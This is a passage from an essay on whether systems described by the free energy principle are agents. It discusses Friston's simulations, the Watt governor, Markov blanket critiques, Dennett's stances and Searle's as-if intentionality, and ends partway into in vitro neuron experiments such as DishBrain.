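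Friston and colleagues emphasise that no one rewarded the agent, but they did choose to give it random input after a miss. If the random input had followed a hit instead, the same agent would presumably have learned to avoid the ball. The tendency to avoid unpredictability may in some sense have been the agent's own, but the people who set up the game linked it to winning at Pong.

In the maze, the agent could detect only whether it was on a permitted white square or a forbidden black one. It explored for 256 steps and did not return to a square until it had visited all of them. Friston and colleagues then gave it a destination. With a weak preference for white squares (1, measured as log odds), it took a shortcut across a black square. With a stronger preference (4), it followed a path of about 20 steps that avoided black squares. The preference thus limited which routes the agent would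 take to its intended destination.

The third task was a version of the Tower of Hanoi, with four coloured balls on three towers and 360 possible arrangements. Two agents that had already learned the possible moves attempted the same 100 problems, with up to 12 moves per problem. Both looked only one move ahead. One had a preference for outcomes that matched the target arrangement and solved only problems that needed four moves or fewer. The other had the target as an intended state, planned backwards from it, and solved all 100 problems, including some that needed eight moves or more.

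The result shows that working backwards from the target is better than choosing whichever next move looks closest to it. Computer scientists have long used similar methods in dynamic programming. The result does not show that only the successful agent had an intention, since that distinction follows from how Friston and colleagues define the word.

### Is the marked state an intention?

The marked state in the Tower of Hanoi program fits the usual definition of an intention fairly well. It represents an arrangement of the balls that does not exist yet, and it guides action because the program uses it to rule out moves. It would also remain the target if the program failed to reach it, for example because someone had glued a ball to its tower. When a ball rolls into the wrong valley, nothing in the ball corresponds to the valley it missed.

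The target is stored explicitly in the computer's memory, and the program reads it. The metal rod contains nothing like that, although we can describe both the program and the rod as minimising free energy. So the success of the simulations doesn't show that every system with a blanket has states that work like intentions. To show that a particular system has them, we would have to look inside it and find them.

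Friston and colleagues also wrote the target into the program, though they note that an agent could instead learn its intended states. They compare writing it in to telling a child what we expect of her. But a child who understands an instruction can still decide not to follow it, whereas the simulated agent has no process for deciding whether to adopt the target.

More recent work does not always require a marked end state. *Active Inference* (2026), which considers how to assess agency in AI systems, calls an action intentional if beliefs and preferences produce it by minimising expected free energy. It compares this definition with Hume's and Davidson's accounts of action. By the paper's definition, the less successful agent in the Tower of Hanoi study also acted intentionally, because it had a model of the moves and a preference for the target.

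The two definitions capture different parts of the ordinary idea of intention. Someone who picks a berry because they like berries acts intentionally, even without planning to. But the marked state is a better model of an intention that exists before any action, such as when someone intends to review a book they haven't opened.

*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) also includes an agent's own actions among the hidden states the agent infers. It suggests that evaluating possible futures is the counterpart of thinking, and raises the question of whether planning with "epistemic intentions" is enough to explain reasoning. Such an intention would aim at finding something out, as when someone opens a box to see what is inside.

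### How far ahead does the model reach?

Some proponents of the free energy principle distinguish agents by the temporal depth of their models, meaning how far into the past or future those models extend. A cup of tea needs no model of the future to cool, because its rate of cooling depends on its present temperature and that of the room. Someone who adds milk to avoid burning their tongue models at least two futures, one with milk and one without. On this view, both processes are directed at an end, but only the drinker is an agent in the full sense.

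Natural selection belongs in the same category as the tea, even though it can produce very complicated organisms, because it favours variants that have already done better and does not compare the likely results of mutations that have not happened. *E. coli* is somewhere in between. Its methyl groups give it a memory of a few seconds, but it does not seem to predict what would happen if it tumbled. Friston and colleagues, in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, similarly use chemotaxis as an example of a largely reflexive response with a short time horizon.

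Temporal depth has the advantage that it comes in degrees and does not require a marked end state. It resembles López-Díaz and Gershenson's proposal that agency begins with anticipation. But it can be hard to measure. The successful agent in the Tower of Hanoi study looked only one move ahead, yet its backward planning could cover 64 moves. We could not tell this from a single choice, because an agent with less temporal depth might have made the same move.

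We also can't tell whose goal a system is pursuing from the depth of its model. A heating controller might use the weather forecast to simulate the next day under several heating schedules and choose the one that keeps the house closest to 20°C. The controller would predict much further ahead than a bacterium does, but the householder would have chosen the temperature.

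## Is the inference in the system or in the modeller's description?

A heating controller that simulates the next day stores its model in memory, where an engineer could find it. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) presents a model of the same general kind for the Watt governor, a machine with no memory to store it in. The example shows how much of an active inference model can come from the modeller.

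The governor regulates the speed of a steam engine. The engine turns a vertical spindle, from which two heavy balls hang on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms closes the steam valve a little. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor a standard example of something that regulates well without representing anything.

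### A model for the governor

Let ψ be the angle between the arms and the vertical, and ω the engine's speed. The engine obeys

I dω/dt = k cos ψ − G

G is the load on the engine, I measures how hard the flywheel is to speed up, and k relates the position of the arms to the force that turns the engine. The speed is steady when the arms are at an angle ψ₀ for which cos ψ₀ = G/k. Close to that angle, the equation becomes

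dω/dt = −(k/I) sin(ψ₀) (ψ − ψ₀)

Baltieri and colleagues recover this equation by treating the governor as an agent that minimises free energy. They give it a generative model, which describes how its observations arise:

ψ = x + z

dx/dt = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

On this reading, the governor observes the angle ψ and attributes it to a hidden state of the engine, x, plus measurement noise, z. It expects x to return to ψ₀ at a rate α, apart from random fluctuations, w.

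Let m be the governor's estimate of x. If the estimate has settled, the free energy is, up to a constant,

F = ½ π_z (ψ − m)² + ½ π_w α² (m − ψ₀)²

The precisions π_z and π_w are 1 divided by the variances of z and w. F therefore adds up two squared prediction errors, one between the estimate and the observation, and one between the estimate and the expected angle. The rest of the derivation needs two assumptions:

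1. *The expected return is very fast.* If α is large, the second error dominates, and F is lowest when m = ψ₀. Action can then reduce F only by bringing ψ closer to ψ₀. Moving down the slope of F gives da/dt = −κ (∂ψ/∂a) π_z (ψ − ψ₀), where a is the action and κ is a learning rate.
2. *The constants have convenient values.* Baltieri and colleagues set κ = 1, ∂ψ/∂a = sin ψ₀ and π_z = k/I.

The result is da/dt = −(k/I) sin(ψ₀) (ψ − ψ₀), which is the engine's equation with a in place of ω.

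The algebra is correct, but it gives us little reason to think that the governor has beliefs. Its estimate stays at ψ₀ whatever the arms do, so perception contributes nothing. The motion also depends only on the product of the three constants, so doubling the precision and halving the learning rate would leave it unchanged, even though the governor would supposedly trust its measurements twice as much. And because π_z = k/I, the model treats a heavier flywheel as making the measurements noisier, although its weight adds no noise to the angle of the arms.

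Even the expected angle depends on the engine's load, which is outside the governor. If connecting another loom raises the load from 50% to 60% of k, the expected angle ψ₀ falls from 60° to about 53°, and the engine settles at a speed about 9% lower.

Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the generative model is an implicit description for an observer. They think this description can be useful, for example in relating control theory to theories of perception, but they think it would be a category mistake to look for z, w or α inside the governor. They compare this mistake to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron, works out the force and then applies it.

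They also say that we could equally treat the engine as the agent, acting to control its observations of the governor. The equation they recover does describe the engine's speed. The mathematics doesn't determine which one is the agent, so they suggest using Barandiaran and colleagues' idea of interactional asymmetry to choose. Neither the engine nor the governor would meet that account's full conditions for agency, because neither maintains itself.

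So we can't infer that a system contains a model just because a model describes it well. Some systems do contain models, though. The program that solved the Tower of Hanoi stored its target and the possible moves, and editing them would have changed its behaviour.

### Two kinds of Markov blanket

A similar problem arises for the boundary between a system and its surroundings. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) traces the Markov blanket to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced it in 1988 for reasoning about networks of variables.

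In an example adapted from Pearl, a burglar or a neighbour's cat may cause movement in a house. Movement sets off an alarm, and a power surge can too. A neighbour, Gloria, phones the owner if she hears the alarm. The Markov blanket of "movement" consists of its direct causes (the burglar and the cat), its direct effect (the alarm) and the alarm's other cause (the surge). Once we know all four, we learn nothing more from Gloria's call about whether anything moved.

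The surge may start miles away, and it belongs to this blanket only because it is another possible explanation of the alarm, so the blanket is not a boundary around the movement. The blanket also depends on which variables we include. If we had never heard of the cat, we would leave it out, and "movement" would have a different blanket even though the house was the same.

Bruineberg and colleagues call this a "Pearl blanket", and use "Friston blanket" for a physical boundary between an agent and its surroundings, such as a cell membrane. Researchers have used Friston blankets to argue about where minds and organisms end. The fallacy is to find a Pearl blanket in a model and conclude, without further argument, that the system has a Friston blanket.

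The two blankets belong to different kinds of research. Scientists do inference *with* a model when they use it to learn about a system, as when they estimate brain activity from scanner readings. In inference *within* a model, the modelled system itself does the inferring, using what reaches it across its boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues think that claims about inference within a model need philosophical premises, and that these premises can't be drawn from the success of the mathematics.

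Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reply that these two interpretations lie on a continuum. They distinguish a system that *is* a model of its environment, from an observer's point of view, from one that *has* a model, and say that this distinction is also a matter of degree. We have some reason to say that a system has a model if that hypothesis yields new, testable predictions. The governor does badly by this standard, because attributing a model to it yields no predictions that we could not already make from the mechanics.

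Once we have chosen the variables, it is a matter of fact whether a Friston blanket makes the inside independent of the outside. A defender of Friston blankets could point to this, but the independence does not always coincide with a physical boundary.

### Physical and statistical boundaries

Suppose two small rooms exchange heat only with a large hall between them. The hall's temperature fluctuates, and the rooms follow it slowly. Even if we know the hall is cool now, finding that one room is warm is evidence that the other is warm too, because the hall may have heated both an hour ago.

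If the rooms drift towards the hall's temperature as fast as the hall drifts towards its usual temperature, and all three have independent random disturbances of equal size, the correlation between the rooms' temperatures is 1/3. Knowing the hall's present temperature reduces this only to 1/5, whereas it would fall to zero if the hall were a Markov blanket between the rooms.

Earlier versions of the free energy principle sometimes defined the blanket by the direct influences between variables and sometimes by statistical independence. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, show that neither condition implies the other. One of their counterexamples has one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable. Each variable returns to zero at a rate of 1, and every influence that the blanket structure permits has a strength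 of −2/3. The internal and external variables never affect each other directly, but a correlation of about 0.15 remains between them when we know the sensory and active states. In another of their examples, the internal and external variables affect each other directly but are independent given the blanket.

Biehl and colleagues also disprove the "free energy lemma", a step in a 2013 derivation by Friston. The lemma is roughly that there is always some belief about the outside, fixed by the internal state alone, whose free energy decreases along the system's average direction of motion. They construct systems for which no such belief exists. Where one does exist, it may be arbitrarily far from the best belief given the evidence. Friston showed that the gap between the two beliefs had zero slope and concluded that the gap itself was zero, but a constant gap of any size also has zero slope.

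Later versions avoid these counterexamples by assigning beliefs to the average or most likely internal state for each state of the blanket. Biehl and colleagues reply that this quantity depends only on the blanket. In the earlier temperature example, the average internal state was just the sensor's reading multiplied by a constant, so it is unclear why the belief should belong to the internal state rather than to the sensor. These criticisms do not affect work that starts by assuming that an agent minimises free energy, as the simulations of Pong and the maze do.

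### How often do the conditions hold?

A counterexample might be a rare exception. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) tested how often the conditions hold in very simple systems, where each variable returns to its average at a rate of 1 while noise and weak linear influences from other variables disturb it.

The derivation they examined needs a Markov blanket. It also requires that the circulating part of the flow does not link the external, sensory, active and internal groups. Aguilera and colleagues compared three patterns of influence:

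| Pattern of influence between groups | Is there a Markov blanket? | Is there no circulating flow between groups? |
|---|---|---|
| General loop of perception and action | To first order; beyond that, only for special values | Not for most values |
| One-way loop | To second order | No |
| Equal influence in both directions | To second order | To first order |

"First order" counts only effects proportional to the strength of the influences, and "second order" also counts products of two influences. If the influences have a strength of 0.1, these products are about 0.01, so even a general loop nearly has a blanket. This happens because the inside and outside barely affect each other, which is not typical of an organism and its food.

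Only the pattern with equal influence in both directions comes close to satisfying both conditions, but it is an odd model of an agent. Biehl and colleagues had found that a similar pair of conditions arranges the groups in a chain, with the external states next to the sensory ones and the internal states next to the active ones. In a bacterium arranged like this, the receptors would not directly affect the signalling proteins inside. Information about the sugar would reach those proteins through the motors, and the motors would not act directly on the surroundings.

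Aguilera and colleagues expected stronger or nonlinear influences to make matters worse in general. In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) then tested two nonlinear models with six variables each. The first joined two Lorenz systems, which are standard models of chaos. An earlier study had found a blanket in an approximation of this model that assumed a normal distribution, but ten million simulated trajectories showed that the model itself has none.

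The second was an Ising model, a network of two-state units that influence one another. When the influence between units was equal in both directions, the network reached equilibrium and had a blanket. Across 10,000 random configurations with unequal influences, networks further from equilibrium tended to be further from having a blanket. This is a problem for a theory of living things, because organisms stay far from equilibrium as long as they live.

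Systems with many more than six variables may behave differently. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites work in which the probability of finding a blanket between parts of a system approaches 1 as the number of variables grows. These blankets are "soft", meaning they need not completely separate the inside from the outside, and a "blanket index" measures how far each one is from a strict blanket.

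This may rescue the claim that organisms have at least approximate blankets. But if nearly every part of a large system has one, we can't use blankets to identify which parts are agents.

### Averages and histories

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues also argue that we may learn little about what a system does from free energy, even when the conditions hold. The derivation uses an average flow, which is the direction in which the system is moving, averaged over all the occasions when the blanket is in a certain state, whatever happened beforehand. This average can be misleading. On a road with equal traffic in both directions, the average velocity of the cars passing a lamp post is zero, though all of them are moving.

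They simulated a system with two external, two internal, one sensory and one active variable, using influences of strength plus or minus 0.1 and a noise level of 0.1. They then compared the most likely external state, given the blanket, with a prediction obtained by following the average flow. The prediction drifted randomly, while the actual value did not.

A more favourable test reduced the noise to 0.001 and removed the agent's influence on its surroundings, so the agent could only observe. The two still drifted apart because small errors accumulated. In another model, which had two variables, the system spiralled towards its resting point while the average flow pointed away from it.

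The principle's defenders accepted most of the mathematics. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, agree that the average of a flow is not generally the flow of the average. They trace the confusion to unfortunate notation in an earlier paper and say that the principle never needed the two to be equal. They also deny that a linear relation between the slopes of free energy and surprisal means the two must produce similar motion. For example, if every arrow in a field points straight at the centre, giving each arrow a quarter turn produces a field that circles the centre. Both fields vanish at the centre, but only the first produces motion towards it.

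This defends the principle by reducing it to a weaker claim. Aguilera and colleagues had already considered the weaker reading, in which a system minimises free energy only on average, and compared it to saying that a population maximises the number of genes it passes on. That might be true of the population and still be of little use in predicting what a particular animal will do next, which depends on what has happened to it. Decisions and intentions belong to individuals, so an average is not enough to establish them.

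Ramstead and Sakthivadivel go further, arguing that the principle leaves open whether any system really minimises free energy or only fits a description in which it does. If they are right, nobody can use the principle alone to determine whether a bacterium makes inferences.

In *Particular flows and attracting sets*, Heins (2022) agrees that the average flow of the internal states does not generally follow the slope of free energy, but argues that the conditions for it to do so are less strict than Aguilera and colleagues suggest. In his example, with one external, one blanket and one internal variable, only circulating flow between the external and blanket variables causes a mismatch. Circulating flow between the blanket and internal variables does not, however strong it is.

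Heins assumes from the start that the system has a Markov blanket, so his example does not show that blankets are common. He also notes that with any circulating flow in the system, the inside and the outside directly influence each other in at least one direction. His model therefore has a statistical boundary but no complete physical one, which supports Bruineberg and colleagues' argument for distinguishing the two.

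### From states to paths

Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, also accepts that the derivations in the critique are largely correct. He thinks they show that probabilities of momentary states are the wrong tool for some systems, and conjectures that using probabilities of whole paths would restore the principle's explanatory power. He grants that the principle would still yield little of interest about linear systems, which he considers uninteresting anyway.

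Using paths does help to define the blanket. The two rooms remained correlated because the hall's past temperatures can't be worked out from its present one. If we knew the hall's whole temperature history, we could learn nothing more about one room from the other. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston and colleagues define the blanket this way, with internal paths independent of external paths given the blanket's path. The path formulation also doesn't require a steady state, which suits organisms that grow and age.

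Using paths also restores some of the history that the average flow leaves out. According to *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), for any given sensory path, the most likely path of the internal and active states minimises a free energy. An actual system may still stray from this path unless random fluctuations are negligible.

Friston and colleagues also assume that the fluctuations are smooth and normally distributed, and that the rule governing the system stays the same over the period studied. The second assumption is harder to accept for living systems over long periods. Their equations describe a path by its position, velocity, acceleration and so on at one moment. This is exact for linear systems, but accurate only over short times for nonlinear ones.

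Even a proof that a system's internal states track its surroundings would not show that it plans. Friston and colleagues' earlier paper, *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, introduces expected free energy, the quantity used to model planning, only by assuming a "precise particle", one whose own behaviour fluctuates little at random. *On Bayesian Mechanics* also notes that expected free energy, unlike variational free energy, is not an upper limit on surprisal.

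The move to paths doesn't change the status of words such as "belief" and "preference" either. The most likely path is the one the system would take without random fluctuations. Friston and colleagues say that we can interpret such paths as the system's preferred ones, but a ball rolling down the side of a bowl also has a most likely path. In their own summary, internal paths "look as if" they are inferring external paths.

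### Is an exact "as if" enough?

One way to understand "as if" is to treat the model as an idealisation. Kirchhoff (2025) defends this view of models of the mind in *The Idealized Mind*, but rejects the argument that a theory must be a mere instrument because it uses idealisations. He and his co-authors call that argument the "literalist fallacy". For example, physicists who treat gas molecules as points can still discover that collisions with the container's walls cause the pressure.

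In *Comments on The Idealized Mind*, Maley quotes Kirchhoff's view that the rules in a computational description of the brain "sit on the side of the computational model, not the target system".

In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston argues that a description of a system as performing inference can be exact. He compares it to an astronomer treating the Moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity. He says this involves no approximation at the scale of the Moon's orbit, although someone planning a landing would need to know about the craters. Similarly, he thinks we can describe brain activity exactly as inference under a generative model at the scale of large populations of neurons. He thinks this equivalence justifies a teleological interpretation of the brain.

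In his *Response to Karl Friston*, Kirchhoff accepts the claim about scale but says the exactness exists only in an idealised model. He compares the model to Galileo's law that a ball released on one side of a U-shaped hollow rises to the same height on the other. Real balls fall short because of friction and air resistance, but this does not make the law worthless. Kirchhoff seems to be right about the Moon, since its uneven mass slightly affects its motion.

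Which of them is right hardly matters for the question of agency, though, because many systems that nobody regards as agents can be described exactly in terms of inference. Examples include the metal rod whose length tracked the temperature and the governor's linearised equation.

Friston himself says that the equivalence can be interpreted in several ways. If we can rewrite a description of neurons as one of inference, we can also rewrite it back, and we cannot tell from the mathematics which one describes what the neurons are really doing. A reader commenting on Kirchhoff's reply makes a related objection. Galileo leaves out a physical property when he ignores friction, but someone who calls neural activity "inference" adds a claim about meaning, which a more accurate equation would not justify.

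Evidence about the parts of the system would help more. Suppose an animal relies less on a sensor when the sensor becomes less reliable. If we found a state in the animal's brain that tracked the sensor's reliability, and altering only that state changed how much the animal relied on the sensor, we would have good reason to say that the animal represents the sensor's reliability. The governor has no such state. The modeller can change π_z on paper and adjust κ to compensate, and the model will still describe the same motion of the balls.

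Agency doesn't require an exact fit either. Someone walking home may get tired, stop to talk to a neighbour or forget which street to take, so no simple model of their beliefs and desires will predict their route exactly. They still intend to get home. The governor's motion near equilibrium fits its equation much better, but the governor does not intend to keep the engine at a steady speed.

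## When is it useful to describe a system as an agent?

Someone playing chess against a computer can ignore its circuits and predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win. If these predictions keep working, the description has captured something about the computer. Philosophers disagree about what that is, and the predictions don't show that the computer really wants anything.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

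In *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2018), beim Graben explains how Dennett uses a chess computer to distinguish three strategies for predicting behaviour, which Dennett calls stances. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts the computer's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. An observer who takes the design stance relies on what the program is designed to do, such as score the possible moves and choose the best. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the computer as a rational opponent that knows the rules and wants to win.

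The design and intentional stances take less work, but they make extra assumptions. If a wire comes loose, the computer may no longer work as designed or play sensible chess, but it will still obey the laws of physics.

Dennett says that a "true believer" is just a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. This seems to make a system's beliefs depend on how clever its observer is. He imagines Martians who can track every particle on Wall Street and predict the closing Dow Jones average days ahead without treating anyone as having beliefs, much as we can predict a thermostat without treating it as having any.

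Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. A broker could order the same shares by phone or in writing, with different movements of the fingers and vocal cords. The Martians could predict whichever movements occurred, but they would not see that the other movements would have had the same result.

### When is a pattern real?

In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", Dennett argues that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item, even if nobody has found that description.

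One of his examples is an image of 900 dots, in which five black squares alternate with four white ones. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Someone could instead describe the squares in a few words and then record which dots are the wrong colour. If each dot has a probability p of being wrong, recording the errors takes about 900 × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Dots with the wrong colour | Bits needed to record the errors |
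|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

At 25% noise the squares are hard to see, but describing the image in terms of them still saves space. At 50% it saves nothing, and the pattern has gone. Similarly, a person's beliefs and desires can be a real pattern in what they do even if they often act out of character. Dennett accepts that two observers may describe the same person differently, one using a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a complicated pattern with few, and that there may be no fact about which is right.

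To support a claim about agency, however, a description in terms of goals has to do better than other short descriptions of the same behaviour. Compression alone is not enough. "It rolls to the bottom and stays there" summarises a long record of a ball's positions very efficiently, but this only shows that the record has a pattern, not that the ball wants anything.

### Searle's thirsty lawn

John Searle thinks usefulness is the wrong test. He distinguishes intrinsic features, which a thing has regardless of what anyone thinks of it, from observer-relative ones, which depend on people's uses and attitudes. A screwdriver's mass is intrinsic, but the object is a screwdriver only because people make and use it as one.

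In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle compares a thirsty person with a lawn that someone calls thirsty because it needs watering. The person's thirst is intrinsic and would exist even if nobody found it useful to mention. The lawn only behaves in some ways as if it were thirsty. Searle says this "as-if intentionality" is not a kind of intentionality. If it were, he argues, everything would have a mind, since we can describe even water running downhill as trying to reach the bottom by the easiest route.

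Searle is right that a useful description need not be literally true. But we can't easily use his distinction to decide about unfamiliar cases, because he connects intrinsic intentionality with consciousness, which we don't know how to detect in a bacterium. Usefulness also separates his two examples better than he suggests. Calling a lawn thirsty helps us predict little more than that it will recover after rain, while calling a person thirsty also helps us predict that they might walk to the kitchen, ask a stranger for water or turn down a salty snack.

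### A frame of reference

A feature can depend on people's attitudes and still be a matter of fact. The value of a banknote depends on what people will accept, but someone who thinks a £20 note is worth £50 is wrong. Perhaps agency also depends on something outside the system, and once we specify what that is, there is a fact about whether the system is an agent.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, defend a view of this kind. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, which they divide into four properties, and argue that we can check each property only after making a choice. Together, these choices form a reference frame:

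| Property | What the frame has to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | A boundary | When someone wields a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings |
| Source of action | A set of causal variables | One causal model of a system may contain an agent while another, with different variables, does not |
| Normativity | A way to tell meaningful goals from trivial ones | A rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock |
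| Adaptivity | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive by some standards but not others |

Since a system needs all four properties to be an agent, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency itself is relative to a frame. They present this as a philosophical argument, and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later work.

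The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the choice of causal variables is arbitrary. We do have to choose them, but some choices are worse than others. A thermostat model that leaves out the sensor cannot predict what will happen when someone warms the sensor with their hand.

*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) gives a clearer example of dependence on a boundary. Two chambers contain gas, and a tiny "demon" controls a door between them, letting molecules pass only from right to left. Wherever the molecules start, all the gas eventually ends up on the left, as if it wanted to shrink. If there are 100 molecules, each equally likely to start on either side, the gas loses 100 bits of entropy.

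However, the demon's memory now contains a record of where the molecules came from. If we count the demon as part of the system, the total entropy has not changed, and the system no longer appears to pursue a goal. Once we have chosen where to draw the boundary, physics determines whether the entropy inside it falls.

Samengo treats any such fall in entropy as enough for an observer to ascribe a goal. That standard is as easy to meet as having an attractor, so frame-dependence doesn't by itself make the notion of a goal more demanding.

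### Is agency relative in the way velocity is?

The term "reference frame" suggests a comparison with velocity. A passenger walking forward on a train travelling at 100 km/h might be moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and we can convert one into the other by adding or subtracting 100. The difference in speed between two passengers is the same in both frames.

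Agency is like velocity in that whether a system is an agent has a definite answer once the frame is specified in enough detail. But Abel and colleagues give no rule for converting answers between frames, and they identify nothing that stays the same in every frame. Entropy in the gas example is more like velocity, because we can calculate the total from the entropies of the gas and the memory and the information they share. The effects of interventions may be the same in every frame. For example, warming a thermostat's sensor turns off the heater whether or not we count the heater as part of the thermostat.

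An agency frame also involves different kinds of choices. Drawing a boundary or choosing variables is like deciding whether to measure speed relative to the train or the ground. Deciding which goals are meaningful is more like deciding how tall someone has to be to count as "tall". Two people who set different limits mean slightly different things by the word, rather than having different frames of reference for height.

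In physics, the train's reference frame is no more correct than the ground's, but we may have good reasons to prefer one frame for agency to another. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose, but suggest predictive or explanatory power as one possible basis.

### Four conditions for a useful description

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, find several advantages in explanations that mention goals. Such explanations can be shorter and need less computation than a step-by-step account, and they can suggest how something might work, although they risk leaving things out. We can turn these advantages into conditions that a description of a system as an agent should meet:

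- *Economy.* It predicts better for its length than a physical description does.
- *New situations.* It still works in circumstances other than those that suggested it.
- *Interventions.* It suggests ways to change the system's behaviour, and they work.
- *No replacement without loss.* Any description that leaves out goals is much longer, less accurate or less general.

We lose nothing by describing a thermostat without reference to a goal. "It wants the room to be at 20°C" is short, predicts what will happen when someone opens a window, and suggests turning the dial to change the temperature, but the same is true of "it switches the heater on below 20°C".

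Magnetic "snakes" look much more like agents. The physicists Alexey Snezhko and Igor Aranson put tiny nickel spheres on the surface of water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres formed long, segmented structures that pumped water out at both ends. When a plastic bead stuck to one end, it blocked the flow there, and the snake began to swim. It picked up loose spheres, grew and went faster, and Aranson joked that it had a bad temper.

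Calling the snake hungry lets us predict that it will collect more spheres, but not that the bead would set it moving or that adjusting the frequency of the magnetic field would have the same effect. The physics explains both. Beim Graben is more sympathetic to the intentional description, because the snakes seem to behave rationally when they select efficient ways to dissipate energy. Even so, a description of the magnetic field and the flow of water is more useful for controlling a snake.

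### Can natural selection replace purposes?

For organisms, the most obvious replacement for an explanation in terms of purposes is an evolutionary one. In *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, Desmond and Huneman distinguish the question of whether agency is part of the world in the way that mass is from the question of whether scientists could explain everything they now explain without mentioning agency.

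It seems we can explain chemotaxis without saying that a bacterium swims towards sugar in order to feed. The cell's chemistry explains how it moves towards sugar, and selection explains why it has that chemistry, since bacteria that had it got more food and left more descendants.

An organism's behaviour is harder to explain by selection alone when its ancestors never encountered surroundings like its own. If selection shaped a mechanism in one environment, and it then produces the right behaviour in a radically different one, its success looks like a lucky coincidence. Someone who says that the organism is pursuing a goal can explain why it changed its behaviour to suit the new conditions.

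A defender of selection can reply that selection also favours flexibility. If the new environment contains the same cues as the old one, it may not be new in the relevant sense. The answer therefore depends partly on what we count as the same environment, and Desmond and Huneman do not take a side. They instead develop a Kantian option, on which rational beings cannot avoid seeing organisms as agents, but agency is not part of the world in the way that mass is. On this view, purpose is what Kant called a regulative principle.

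In a new environment, an organism's behaviour sometimes works against the goal we attribute to it. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, mention insects that lay their eggs on glass panes and car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. We will expect this mistake if we know which cue the insect responds to and why that cue used to be reliable, but not if we say only that the insect is trying to lay its eggs in water.

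Describing a system as having purposes is more useful when the system learns. A rat that learns to open a new kind of box may do something that none of its ancestors did. Natural selection explains why rats can learn, but not why this rat now pushes the lid. To explain that without saying "it wants the food", we would also need to know how the rat learns and what has happened to it, and the explanation would usually be much longer.

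### Neurons that play Pong

The simulated game of Pong in which an agent learned to avoid unpredictable input was based on an experiment with living cells. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*) grew neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells on chips covered with electrodes, and called the system DishBrain.

Eight electrodes stimulated each culture in a pattern that depended on the ball's position, and activity in other regions of the culture moved the paddle up or down. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same brief burst. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of random stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues used active inference to predict that the cultures would learn to avoid misses, as the simulated agent later did.

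They compared the first 5 minutes of play with the last 15 in 399 sessions:

| Player | Sessions | Did rallies get longer? |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons (9 cultures) | 101 | Yes (t = 6.15) |
| Human neurons (11 cultures) | 138 | Yes (t = 10.44) |
| Chips with no cells | 80 | No |
| Neurons with no information about the ball | 42 | No |
| A program that moved the paddle at random | 38 | No |

Dividing t by the square root of the number of sessions gives a rough effect size of 0.6 standard deviations for the mouse neurons and 0.9 for the human ones. These are fairly large effects, but the 239 sessions came from only 20 cultures, so they were not independent tests. The human neurons also started worse than the chips with no cells, which gave them more room to improve. In the last 15 minutes, both kinds of neuron outperformed all the controls.

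A second experiment varied the feedback after a miss. Cultures improved significantly over a session only when they received random stimulation. When stimulation stopped for a while instead, they did not improve significantly, but they still played better than cultures whose ball bounced on without interruption. Learning did not reliably carry over between sessions.

Active inference was useful here because it led to an unusual form of feedback that worked. But Kagan and colleagues also offer an explanation that does not require the neurons to prefer anything. Predictable stimulation may stabilise the connections that produced a hit, while random stimulation may disrupt those that led to a miss. The culture would then resemble Ashby's homeostat, which kept changing its settings until it reached a combination that worked.

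One measurement fits the surprise explanation rather badly. Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of the neurons' activity as an indirect measure of surprise. Entropy rose more after silence than after random stimulation, even though silence produced less learning. They call their results supportive but not conclusive.

The word "sentience" in the title caused a separate dispute. Fuat Balcı and colleagues objected to the claims of intelligence and sentience in a 2023 letter to *Neuron*, and Kagan and colleagues defended their terminology in a reply. They had defined sentience in the original paper as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. The homeostat might be sentient by that definition too. Most people use the word for the capacity to feel, which the experiment did not test.

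Calling a system an agent can matter ethically and commercially as well as scientifically. *Playing Brains* discusses the ethical challenges of "silicon sentience", and Kagan and colleagues disclosed in their 2021 preprint that two of them worked for a start-up and had an interest in related patents.

### Predicting what neurons will learn

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) set a stricter test in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*. They accept that free energy can arguably describe any biological data after the fact, so they used it to predict data they had not used to build the model.

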